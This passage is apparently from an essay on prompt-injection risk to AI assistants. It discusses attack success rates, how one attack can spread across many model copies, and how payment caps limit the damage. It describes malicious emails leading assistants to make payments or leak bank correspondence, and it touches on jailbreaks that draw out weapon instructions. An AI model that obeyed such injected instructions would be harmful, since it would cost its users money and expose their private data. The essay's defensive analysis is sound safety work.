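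The point about responsibility is a good one, because a user can't retrain the model, and following OpenAI's advice, such as giving narrow instructions and staying logged out of websites where possible, makes the agent less useful. The contrast between teachable people and unfixable software is less convincing, because phishing training hardly helped the hospital staff in San Diego, while training has greatly reduced successful attacks on some models. The Decoder also doubts that anyone should use agents for banking, partly because targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than 30% of the time. Later models have done much better, though against different attacks.

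Scale is a more important difference. Copies of a model resemble each other far more than people do, so an attack that works reliably on one can hijack many others within seconds, before one copy can warn another.

The developer can also replace every copy, so the damage depends on how quickly it notices the attack. If an attack reaches 1,000 assistants an hour and works on half of them, it will have worked on 1,000 if the fix takes two hours and 24,000 if it takes two days.

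Companies can tolerate employees who sometimes fall for a lie because the companies cap how much each employee can pay out. OpenAI's comparison of AI assistants to employees supports accepting an imperfect assistant only where similar limits apply to it.

### Matching the rate to the damage

How low the success rate has to be depends on how much is lost in each successful attack. Suppose 1,000 malicious emails a year reach a company's assistants, and the company will accept an average loss of $10,000 a year. If each successful attack costs the company D dollars, the highest acceptable rate is 10,000 / (1,000 × D), or 10/D.

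| Worst thing the assistant can do | Loss per success | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add a false calendar entry | $100 | 10% |
| Make a payment of up to $1,000 | $1,000 | 1% |
| Make a payment of up to $1 million | $1 million | 0.001% |

Some models already resist more than 99% of attacks in static tests, so an attack success rate of 1% is a realistic aim. About 300 attacks with no successes would support that rate for attacks like those tested, while a rate of 0.001% would take about 300,000. Capping payments at $1,000 lets the company accept a success rate a thousand times higher, and is far easier than making the model a thousand times more robust.

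The calculation is wrong if an attacker has practised elsewhere and sends only emails that work. All 1,000 might then succeed, and payments of $1,000 each would cost the company $1 million. The company therefore needs a limit on the total its assistants can pay in a day, as well as on each payment. Setting both limits for the worst case David C describes, an attacker with direct access to the tools, is safer than relying on the success rate the model's developer reports.

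Averages are also a poor guide when a single successful attack would be intolerable. The user can correct a false calendar entry, but she can't take back bank correspondence that the stranger has read. If she could not accept that loss even once, a fixed limit should make it impossible for the assistant to send the correspondence outside, because training can only make that less likely.

Jailbreaks are the hardest case, because a spending limit can't reduce the harm from an explanation of how to build a weapon, and a filter that might catch the explanation isn't guaranteed to work either. A developer who can't accept even one such answer would have to keep the knowledge out of the model or keep the model away from anyone who might misuse it.
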